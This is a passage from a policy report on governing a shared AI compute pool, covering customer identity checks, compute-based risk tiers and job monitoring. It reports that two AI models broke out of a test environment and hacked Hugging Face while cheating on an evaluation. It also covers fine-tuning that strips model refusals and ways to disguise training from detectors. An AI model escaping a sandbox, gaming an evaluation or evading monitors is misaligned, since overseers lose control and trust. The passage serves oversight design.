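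Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI computing. They argued that a cloud provider can cut off remote access at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export. They also noted that providers already track how much each customer uses for billing. US providers would identify every customer whose total computing exceeded a threshold and report those that matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4, then a leading model.

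That threshold suits a national regulator overseeing a handful of companies, but it is far too high for a compute pool. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 14 million GPU-hours, or 8 percent of the example pool's yearly capacity. Hardly any project would reach the threshold. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller dangerous models, which they leave to other safeguards. A pool's staff already read an application for every project, so they can do at least a light check on everyone.

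In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed a wider role for compute providers, including keeping records, verifying what customers report and cutting off those who break the rules. They judged identity checks feasible for large customers, but warned that people can fake names, billing addresses and the apparent location of their computers. Customers can hardly falsify the provider's own record of which machines they used and for how long.

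The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers would have had to identify foreign customers and report dealings with foreigners that could lead to the training of certain large AI models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). They would also have had to find the beneficial owner of every account, including American ones, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws would make the proposal ineffective.

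A 2023 executive order led to a proposed rule that would require cloud providers to check their customers' identities. The consultation on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, which is the last step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, and no final rule has followed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) incorrectly treats the order as having already imposed these checks.

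Export law still contains parts of the idea. To comply with the remote-access rule of November 2026, an operator has to trace who ultimately owns each customer. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators to reassess their customer checks because of the rule. The rule counts the chips a customer can use at one time, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to count total FLOP. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also uses total FLOP, with an accounting method from Heim and colleagues. Auditors would compare allocation logs, bills and usage data to work out how much computing each customer had received.

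The Council of the European Union requires more than the screening duty in the gigafactory tender. Each hosting agreement must also hold non-EU users to the same conditions as non-EU members of the consortium. For its existing machines, EuroHPC JU decides eligibility by where an applicant is established, so a company in Lyon can qualify even if its owner lives in North Korea. A shared facility therefore has no complete procedure to copy, but it can assemble one from these proposals.

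### The check, step by step

Suppose a 30-person company in a member country asks the example pool for 600,000 GPU-hours to train a model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins. The safety body's staff would work through seven steps, most adapted from Egan and Heim's checklist.

1. Staff establish the company's identity. It gives its registered name, legal form, address, tax number and proof of incorporation, and lists its directors. Staff look these up in the official company register themselves, because an applicant can forge a certificate more easily than a register entry.
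2. Staff trace the controlling owners through every holding company to living people. Egan and Heim use a US definition that covers anyone with at least 25 percent of a company or substantial control over it by other means. The second part catches an investor who owns 10 percent but can choose the chief executive. Registers are less help than they were in 2023. The US government has since exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the federal register, and the EU's Court of Justice had already ended general public access to European registers. The applicant should therefore supply an ownership chart with evidence.
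3. Staff compare the company, its owners and its directors with sanctions lists. Many people share a name, so a match on the name alone leads to a comparison of birth dates and birthplaces.
4. The company explains its funding. Computing time may be free, so staff ask who pays the salaries and who has rights to the results. A foreign sponsor could own no shares and still receive the finished weights under a research contract.
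5. The company states its purpose, including what the model will do, what data it will learn from and who will receive the weights. Staff cannot easily verify such a statement, as Egan and Heim concede, but they can check whether the request fits it. If similar published models needed 60,000 GPU-hours, the company should explain why it wants ten times as many.
6. Everyone who will log in proves their identity with an official document, in person or by live video, and receives a personal account with a physical security key. Egan and Heim also want providers to confirm that customers are real legal entities, so that an AI system cannot obtain computing for itself. If the company runs AI agents on the machines, each should work under the account of a named employee who answers for it.
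7. Staff repeat the relevant step when the owners, funding, purpose or team changes. The company has five working days to report a change, and a new team member cannot log in before passing step six.

Banks are moving towards re-checks of this kind. A US Treasury proposal in November 2026 would permanently end their duty to identify a company's owners again each time it opens an account (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026). Similarly, a university group need not prove its identity again for its fourth allocation of the year, but a company that changes hands during its first should go back to step two. Sanctions lists can change even when a user's details do not, so the pool's software should screen all current names against them every night.

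### How much to ask of each applicant

A student who wants to try out a small model has no board of directors and should not need a lawyer to apply. The example pool could set three levels:

| Size of award | Typical applicant | What the pool asks for | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GPU-hours | Student or teacher | University login, identity document, supervisor's confirmation, a paragraph on purpose, list screening | 1 working day |
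| 1,000 to 500,000 GPU-hours | Research group or small company | All seven steps; public universities skip the ownership step | 2 working days |
| Over 500,000 GPU-hours | Laboratory or company training a large model | All seven steps, owners down to 10 percent, funding contracts, an interview, enquiries to member governments | 10 working days |

The top level corresponds to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers. Heim and colleagues say it can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Such a report would be excessive for a student but reasonable for an award worth at least €1 million. The pool has enough computing time for at most 350 awards of that size a year, and will probably make far fewer.

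The levels apply to an applicant's total awards over the year, to stop applicants from splitting requests to avoid stricter checks, as some bank customers split payments to stay below a reporting threshold. The size of an award determines only how much paperwork is proportionate. Small awards can also be dangerous, so the safety body must be able to move any applicant up a level because of what the project involves.

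### Whose lists apply

United Nations sanctions bind all eight owners. EU sanctions also bind the pool's company if it is in the EU. Some American lists apply through the conditions on the company's chips, and members may also keep their own national lists.

Refusing anyone who appears on any of these lists could break the law. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, although it does not cover the export controls on chips. A blanket rule would also let any member government veto the others' users, such as a rival's laboratory, by adding them to its list. The example pool should refuse applicants whom the host's law or a binding supplier condition excludes. A match on another member's national list should lead to a closer review, and the safety body should make the decision.

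Lists of sanctioned firms seldom name every company those firms own. A US rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on listed firms to these companies, but the government then suspended it until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The pool should screen users' owners whether or not the rule is in force, because a listed firm can register a new, unlisted subsidiary in a few days.

### State laboratories and mutual recognition

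The ownership step is not useful for a member's own state laboratory, because the laboratory is known to exist and its owner is a government that also owns part of the pool. The open questions are what the work is for, who will receive the model and whether the people logging in work at the laboratory. The sponsoring government can confirm who works there. The safety body should judge the purpose and the recipient, using reviewers from other countries, and a named senior official should sign the statement of purpose.

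Checking ordinary applicants entirely through the pool's central office would be wasteful, because a Finnish agency can read the Finnish company register and telephone a Finnish university far more easily than an office abroad can. Under mutual recognition, each member's agency would verify identities, company records and logins for applicants established in its country, and the other seven members would accept the results. The safety body would still screen applicants against lists and check their funding and purpose, because a government may want to overlook problems with a favoured company.

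FATF's standards similarly let a bank rely on another institution's checks, but the bank remains responsible for the result. FATF also publishes a list of countries with inadequate safeguards and calls on members to examine customers from those countries more closely. The example pool could monitor its members on a small scale by repeating the checks on at least 20 randomly chosen files from each country every year, or at least 160 in total. A flat 5 percent sample would cover only a few files from the smallest members, too few to reveal careless work. If an agency's files contained serious errors, the safety body would take over its checks until the agency had corrected them.

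Judging by the history of banking, this kind of auditing is essential. Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

Even if the eight members recognise each other's checks, a refused applicant can still go elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes this weakness in know-your-customer (KYC) checks generally. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about evasion, but US antitrust law may restrict such sharing among competitors. Public facilities compete less for customers, so they could more easily exchange the names of organisations they have refused. Sharing the names of individuals is harder to justify, because a mistaken refusal could count against a researcher across Europe.

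### Personal data and nationality

Know-your-customer (KYC) files contain passports, home addresses and sometimes suspicions about the applicant. For a pool in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation limits what staff may collect, how long they may keep it and what else they may use it for. It also restricts the use of criminal records and the transfer of personal data outside the EU, which matters if some members are not EU countries. People are generally entitled to human review of important decisions that software makes about them. The simplest way to comply is for the safety body and the applicant's home agency to hold the file, while other governments learn only the result of the check.

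Deleting identity files quickly protects applicants but makes it harder to investigate a harmful model later. Heim and colleagues favour keeping records partly so that investigators can trace such a model to its developer. The example pool could keep identity files for two years after a project ends, and longer only if the project produced a restricted model.

Governments are often tempted to use identity information for other purposes. In June 2026 the US Treasury encouraged banks to flag signs that a customer might lack legal immigration status, as Sweet (2026) reports in *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown*. FinCEN's November proposal on collecting information about company owners also deals with immigration status, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Researchers at a compute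 pool might reasonably fear that a member country's immigration or tax office would obtain their files. The treaty should forbid any use of these files beyond the pool's security and safety, except under court orders in serious criminal cases.

Nationality is the most sensitive item to record. The pool needs it because a supplier's government may restrict access by nationality at short notice. But EU law forbids discriminating between EU citizens by nationality, and broader exclusions can also fail in court. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the government for excluding Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and courses, which the government had defended as a way to carry out UN sanctions.

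Egan and Heim's risk factors include a company's ties to a "country of concern", such as having directors currently affiliated with that country's research institutions. A current post at a military institute is relevant because the institute can give the person orders. A person's birthplace, or a degree earned fifteen years ago, is much weaker evidence. In the example pool, nationality alone could prompt a question but not a refusal, unless a binding law required one.

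### What a flag is worth

Even a good check will mostly flag honest people, because malicious applicants are rare. Suppose the example pool receives 2,000 applicants in a year, of whom 10 are malicious. The check flags 80 percent of malicious applicants and wrongly flags 3 percent of honest ones:

- Malicious applicants flagged: 10 × 80 percent = 8.
- Honest applicants flagged: 1,990 × 3 percent = about 60.
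- Total flags: about 68, of which 8 are right, or 12 percent.

The pool should therefore investigate flagged applicants before deciding whether to refuse them. If it turned away everyone it flagged, it would reject seven or eight honest applicants for each malicious one, and would still admit two malicious applicants.

Reducing false alarms does more to make flags useful than raising detection does. With perfect detection and the same 3 percent of false alarms, 14 percent of flags would be right. Cutting false alarms to 1 percent would raise that to 29 percent, even with only 80 percent detection. Asking for a date of birth before flagging a matching name is an easy way to reduce false alarms.

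Investigators make mistakes too. If they correctly refuse seven of the eight malicious applicants and wrongly refuse three of the 60 honest ones, three of their ten refusals are errors. Appeals are then a normal part of the system, and someone who took no part in the original decision should hear them.

The checks would take about three and a half full-time staff, less than a tenth of the 45 that the safety body can afford. First checks on 2,000 applicants, at an average of 90 minutes each, take 3,000 hours. Investigating 68 flags for ten hours each adds 680 hours, and 50 top-level reviews of 40 hours each add 2,000. The total is 5,680 hours, and each person works 1,600 hours a year. If the false-alarm rate were 10 percent, there would be 207 flags, and investigating the extra flags would take nearly one more full-time person.

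An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Transliteration from Arabic, Chinese or Korean often produces several spellings of one name and one spelling of several names. Suppose 200 honest applicants have such names and the software wrongly flags 15 percent of them, or 30 people. The other 30 false alarms fall on the remaining 1,790 honest applicants, a rate of 1.7 percent. The overall rate is still 3 percent, but applicants with transliterated names are about nine times as likely as the others to face an investigation. The pool should publish false-alarm rates by nationality wherever the groups are large enough to protect individuals' privacy.

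These rates are assumptions, and a real pool would not know how many malicious applicants it had missed. It could estimate its detection rate by submitting applications from invented front companies to its own staff and to the members' agencies. Ten such tests a year would show whether the rate was closer to 80 percent or 20 percent.

### How checks fail

Each way past the check leaves different traces:

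| Failure | Why the check passes | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Front company | The registration is real, but the named owners act for someone else | A new firm with few staff, directors who cannot explain the project, a request out of proportion to the business |
| Shared account | A cleared user lends a login to someone who has not passed the check | Logins from distant places within an hour, or one person apparently working around the clock |
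| Stolen account | The rightful user passed the check | A new device or country, followed by changed contact details or an unfamiliar kind of work |
| Sale of the company | The old owners passed the check | New directors in the company register, a new email domain |
| Lenient home agency | A member approves applicants without examining them | Very few flags from one country, or identical wording in its files |
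| Honest user with a harmful project | Every answer is true | None in the identity check; the planned data, the model's purpose or later tests may reveal it |

Front companies are the hardest impostors to catch because a patient sponsor can set one up with real offices and employees and a modest record of published work. Interviewing the technical director helps, since someone who has planned a training run can discuss its details for an hour. Physical security keys make stolen passwords much less useful, but a user can still hand the key to someone else.

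Identity checks will not catch an honest user whose project is harmful. The university group whose model finds software flaws, for example, would pass all seven steps, and stricter questions about its members' passports would only delay it.

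## Sorting projects by risk before time is awarded

The safety body has to judge each project as well as check who its users are. For a thorough review, two specialists might each spend 40 hours on the plan, the data and the starting model, and the body's members might spend another 20 hours in total reaching a decision. At 100 hours per project, reviewing 2,000 projects a year would take 125 full-time staff. The example pool can afford about 45 for all of its safety body's work.

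Regulators are short of reviewers too. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to the most advanced models. The unit that uses these powers has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The pool therefore needs a quick way to find the projects that deserve 100 hours. Planned compute, the amount of arithmetic applicants expect their project to use, is a good first filter because they already have to estimate it when they ask for time.

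### Compute thresholds in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data typically takes about that much. Some models that meet these criteria are not general-purpose, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech, and some that don't meet them are. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the figure in July.

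Developers can challenge the Act's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP by arguing that their model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

Anyone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find or estimate the original training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

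The US federal government revoked its reporting threshold in January 2025. But Illinois, California and New York have each set one at 10^26 FLOP, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, California and New York count compute used for later fine-tuning toward the threshold and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

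At the planning rate of 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, these thresholds mean the following for the example pool:

| Threshold | FLOP | GPU-hours | Time on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23 | 69,000 | 3.5 hours |
| EU: major modification of the 100-billion-weight model | 2 × 10^24 | 1.4 million | 3 days |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 6.9 million | 2 weeks |
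| California, New York, Illinois: frontier model | 10^26 | 69 million | 21 weeks |

The American threshold is of no use for sorting the pool's projects, because reaching it would take 21 weeks of the whole machine and hardly any project would receive that much time. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is also high, since the 100-billion-weight model, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, falls below it.

EuroHPC's Fast Lane limit of 50,000 GPU-hours falls just below the 10^23 FLOP threshold on H100-class chips. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format, and *Measuring Training Compute*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends the same. A team that trains in an 8-bit format could therefore reach 10^23 FLOP in about 35,000 GPU-hours, within the Fast Lane limit. The pool should set its limits in FLOP and halve the equivalent GPU-hours for 8-bit training.

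### Checking an applicant's estimate

The European Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute and allows an error of 30 percent:

- From the hardware: number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × the share of that speed achieved.
- From the model: 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

The pool should ask larger projects for both estimates, because a mismatch can reveal an error or an undeclared plan. For example, an applicant might request a million GPU-hours, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, to train a model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. The second formula gives only 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the request. NAIRR's *Generalized Resource Estimation*, the guidance for applicants to a shared American research facility, suggests adding 20 to 30 percent for retries and debugging early in a project, which is too little to explain the gap. The team may plan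 to repeat the run many times with different settings or to train a much larger model.

The formula based on weights is less reliable for models that use only some of their weights on each token. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses this kind of problem and the need for standard methods. For these models, reviewers should rely on the hardware estimate, which the pool can later compare with its own records.

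### The case against relying on compute

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) questions whether training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating a model's risk. There are at least five ways to get a capable model, or dangerous results from one, without a large training run.

Developers keep finding better algorithms that reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed halves every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points to the Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, which includes small models that people can run on their own computers, and notes that such models may fall below the thresholds for the AI Act's strictest duties.

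Distillation trains a small model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger model toward the small model's total. Mondaq reported that New York's original law had a separate test for distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. Legislators then replaced the law's definition of covered models with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

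**Fine-tuning an open model.** Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards. The pool's 42-GPU-hour example uses more compute than these cases needed, but only about 1/33,000 of the EU's limit for a major modification of the same model.

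In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it took about 147,000 GPU-hours to turn its V3 model into R1, which reasons step by step and came close to the best models of the time. Training V3 had taken about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Another developer could have made the same change with about 5 percent of the original compute, far below the one-third limit.

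Running a finished model adds nothing to its training compute, however heavily a project uses it. At a tenth of the chips' peak speed, 50,000 GPU-hours would let the 100-billion-weight model process around 90 billion tokens, enough to search a great deal of software for flaws. Inference is also getting cheaper. Gomes cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

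The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning, where researchers have removed safeguards directly. The effect of better algorithms is harder to measure, and applying my halving rate to any particular ability would be a guess.

### Why compute is still a useful filter

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes this point and adds that a compute provider can verify the figure without seeing confidential details of the model. Using more compute also costs more, so most small teams fall below a threshold. Better algorithms make a threshold less reliable, but gradually enough for regulators to adjust it.

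These arguments are stronger for a shared facility than for a national regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that existing laws rely on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them. A shared facility awards computing time and records how it is used, although it cannot see what a team has done on other machines.

Plans to use a large amount of compute are therefore a good reason to examine a project, but a small amount is weak evidence that the project is safe. In the example pool, planned compute could raise a project's level of review, but a low figure could not cancel another warning sign.

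There is also disagreement about whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP and that the European Commission had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10^26. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, since the frontier keeps moving.

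A compute pool, by contrast, needs to catch models that could do a given amount of harm. Training such models takes less compute every year, which is a reason for a lower threshold. The example pool should start its closest review at 10^24 FLOP, or about 690,000 GPU-hours. That would cover the 100-billion-weight model, and the pool has enough capacity for at most 250 projects that large a year. Its governments should review the threshold annually but not lower it automatically. Once anyone can download a model with a certain ability, another model with the same ability adds less risk, and continually lowering the threshold would eventually overload reviewers with routine work.

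### Triggers that do not depend on size

Some features of a project should lead to closer review even if it needs only one GPU-hour. The application form should ask about each of them in plain terms:

- **Dangerous training data.** This includes data on what makes pathogens more contagious or deadly, data on highly toxic chemicals, and working code for breaking into computers. Ordinary medical records, harmless protein data and normal source code would not count, or the rule would catch most of biology and computer science.
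- **Removal of safeguards.** The project aims to make a model stop refusing harmful requests, or is likely to have that effect.
- **Autonomous agents.** The project runs agents that can reach outside networks, start new jobs or use passwords without a person approving each step.
- **Automated AI research.** An AI system chooses and runs experiments to improve AI models, and uses the results to plan the next round. A researcher who writes code with an AI assistant but decides which experiments to run would not trigger this rule.
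- **A capable starting model.** The project fine-tunes, distils or runs a model that the safety body has put on a list because of its abilities.

Agents have already proved dangerous. Stan describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They were trying to cheat on their evaluation. The European Commission excludes evaluations from training compute, so a filter based only on training compute would have scored this work at zero.

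Automated research is a trigger for closer review because a series of small experiments can produce a model that nobody described in the application. The team should say in advance how many rounds of experiments the system may run and when a person will examine the results.

The starting-model trigger needs a lighter response than the others. Many useful projects adapt a strong open model, for example to translate legal documents or answer questions about tax. If each needed 100 hours of review, the safety body would have little time for anything else. A capable starting model should therefore lead to a short specialist review, and to a full review only if another trigger also applies.

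### The three tiers

The example pool could combine compute and triggers as follows. A "narrow" model is one that can do only a limited set of tasks, such as forecasting weather.

| Tier | Which projects | What the applicant submits | Who reviews it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10^23 FLOP, with no trigger | A short form on purpose, data, starting model, planned compute and who will receive the weights | One staff member | 1 working day |
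| 2 | General-purpose models from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP; narrow models above 10^23; projects with a capable starting model and no other trigger | The form, two compute estimates, a list of datasets and a release plan | One specialist | 5 working days |
| 3 | General-purpose models above 10^24 FLOP; any project with one of the other four triggers | All of the above, plus a safety plan covering possible misuse, testing and protection of the weights | Two specialists, then three of the safety body's five members | 10 working days |

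A project goes in the highest tier it fits, and that tier also determines which tests the model must pass later. For inference projects, the FLOP limits would apply to the total computation in the award, so that heavy use of a model counts too. An estimate within 30 percent of a limit would put the project in the higher tier, since the European Commission treats an error of that size as normal.

Identity checks can run at the same time. A project may need a light identity check and a heavy risk review, or the reverse.

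If 1,600 of the 2,000 projects fall into Tier 1, 300 into Tier 2 and 100 into Tier 3, the reviews take about eight full-time staff:

- Tier 1: 1,600 × 15 minutes = 400 hours.
- Tier 2: 300 × 8 hours = 2,400 hours.
- Tier 3: 100 × 100 hours = 10,000 hours.
- Total: 12,800 hours, at 1,600 hours per person a year.

Nearly four-fifths of the effort goes to 5 percent of the projects. The estimate is sensitive to how broadly the safety body defines the triggers, because every 100 additional Tier 3 projects require about six more people.

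Most triggers rely on the applicant's own description, so they can miss risky projects. A team can deliberately leave a dataset off the list or fail to see that its data is dangerous. Staff should therefore give a random 5 percent of Tier 1 projects a Tier 2 review, to measure how often the short form misses something. Reviewing these 80 projects would take 640 hours a year, less than half of one person's time.

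Projects also change after approval, so a clearance should cover only the data, starting model and compute listed in the application. If a team wants to add a new dataset or exceed its tier's compute limit, it should have to apply again first. The scheduler can enforce the compute limit automatically, but a change of data is harder to notice.

### Three applications

A national weather service asks for 2 million GPU-hours to train a forecasting model. At 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and €4 million, this is one of the largest requests of the year. But the model cannot write text or code, and its data consists of temperature, wind and satellite measurements, so the project goes into Tier 2. A specialist confirms that the model is narrow and approves the request within two days. The identity check on such a large award may well take longer than the risk review.

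A doctoral student asks for 42 GPU-hours to study how refusals work by removing them from an open model with 100 billion weights. The time is worth €84, and the request would be in Tier 1 on size alone, but removing safeguards puts it in Tier 3. The specialists find the research worthwhile and recommend approval on condition that the altered weights stay on the pool's machines and the student deletes them afterwards.

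That review costs over €9,000 in staff time, about a hundred times as much as the computing. Repeating it for every similar experiment would waste staff time and discourage safety research. The safety body could instead clear the student's group for one year to run such experiments on a list of older models, for which versions without refusals are already easy to download. An experiment on a stronger model would still need its own review.

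The drug company from the identity-check example asks for 600,000 GPU-hours, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, to predict how drugs bind to proteins. Because its model is narrow, this much compute puts the project in Tier 2. The specialist then sees that one dataset labels thousands of compounds by how toxic they are to humans. The company wants to use these labels to discard harmful drug candidates, but someone else could use the same model to search for poisons. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, showed this was possible by changing a drug-discovery model to select for toxicity instead of against it. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

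The specialist moves the project to Tier 3. The company can then either remove the most dangerous compounds from the data and return to Tier 2, or keep them and submit a safety plan. Removing them is quicker but may make the model worse at recognising toxic drugs, which could eventually harm patients. The safety body should let the company choose, but if the company keeps the compounds, there should be strict limits on who can use the finished model.

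## Monitoring jobs, protecting models and responding to incidents

Once a project with a safety clearance is running, the pool has to check that the team is doing the work it described, preferably without reading its code or data.

### What the operator can see

Operators already collect much of the data needed for monitoring because they use it for billing and maintenance. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this includes the type and number of accelerators, the hours used, the network traffic and the power draw. Every recent Nvidia GPU also reports its temperature, clock speeds, memory use and how busy it is. Taking nine such readings a second from each of the 20,000 accelerators in the example pool would produce about 62 gigabytes a day, which is very little for a supercomputer.

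The readings contain no text, weights or program code, so they reveal little about a project's purpose. For example, a model that designs medicines would look the same in them as one that designs poisons.

### Telling training from inference

Training leaves physical traces that inference does not. Calculating how to change the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as making a prediction. In large training jobs, the chips also stop calculating about once a second to exchange results, and their power draw falls each time.

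Three studies used such traces to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari read the GPUs' own counters once a second (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a single meter for a whole site (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). All three teams also tried to disguise training as other work.

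| Study | Evidence | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulations only | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

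The first method suits a compute pool best. Software can forge the counters' readings only if it controls the machine, and the pool's users don't have that control. Rahman and Tajdari also detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once, as any large run must. The low figures in the table come from small jobs whose designers had studied the detector. Removing a model's refusals also takes only a small job, so someone who had studied the detector might be able to hide it.

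The site-wide meter is less useful in a pool because a pool runs many legitimate training jobs together, whereas Kimpson and colleagues gave one job 90 percent of the computing power in their simulations. The meter would work better at a federated site that claims to run only inference, because the other members would not have to trust the site's operator.

Disguising a training job also makes it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The only one that evaded the site-wide detector required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. At 93 percent more, the 100-billion-weight model would need 8.1 million GPU-hours instead of 4.2 million, and a team would have to explain why it wanted that many.

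False alarms limit what the pool can do automatically. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly labelled about 3 percent of non-training work as training. If teams declared 1,000 jobs as inference in a month and five were training, the detector would flag all five and about 30 correctly declared jobs. As with identity checks, staff should ask about a flagged job before they act on it.

### Comparing use with approval

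*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests asking customers to declare their workloads and using the declarations as a reference point. A pool already has this information in its application forms, so its software can compare each job with the approved compute, type of work and number of accelerators.

Counting GPU-hours alone would miss a switch to 8-bit training. Suppose a team has approval to train a general-purpose model in a 16-bit format for 400,000 GPU-hours, or 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. By switching to 8-bit, it could reach about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time and cross the limit for Tier 3. The H100's built-in performance counters can record the arithmetic a job performs, so the pool should use them for every project in Tier 2 or 3.

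A team could also split a run among several accounts. Four projects that each use 200,000 GPU-hours perform 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP apiece, which puts them in Tier 2. If all four contribute to one model, the total is 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP and the model belongs in Tier 3. The pool's rule of adding up computing time by model catches this only if staff can link the accounts. They can look for three signs:

- **People and money.** The accounts have the same owner, funder or technical lead.
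- **Files.** One project loads weights that another has saved. The storage system can record this without anyone opening the files.
- **Network traffic.** Jobs under different accounts exchange data while they run.

Network traffic is the weakest of these signs because machines can train a model together while communicating only occasionally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites INTELLECT-1, which its developers trained on scattered machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. File records are better evidence, but they don't cover training done elsewhere if a team takes weights away, trains them and brings them back. Teams should have to declare outside training whenever they upload a model.

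The software must also avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose a team spends 5 × 10^23 FLOP on a base model, trains two versions of it with another 5 × 10^22 each, and merges them. Adding the two versions' totals would give 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and wrongly put the project in Tier 3. Counting the base once gives the correct figure, 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### What the chips can prove

All these checks depend on the pool's software and staff. Governments that distrust each other would prefer evidence from the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the feasibility of 20 mechanisms in April 2026, including these:

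| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| On-site inspection | Deployable now |
| Classifying workloads | Deployable now with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
| Checking a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant FLOP meter on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Attesting what a job did | Needs research and development |
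| Training that starts only with several parties' digital signatures | Speculative |

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key built in at the factory. The H100 can already attest to its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, so the example pool could check every night that nobody had altered the firmware. Proving that a run on 10,000 chips stayed under a FLOP limit or avoided a certain dataset is much harder. According to the taxonomy, the protected mode that such proofs rely on did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs.

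Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also have security gaps. Their protections depend partly on a separate processor, and manufacturers do not promise that such protections will withstand physical attacks, according to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The taxonomy cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, so a treaty drafted now should not depend on them.

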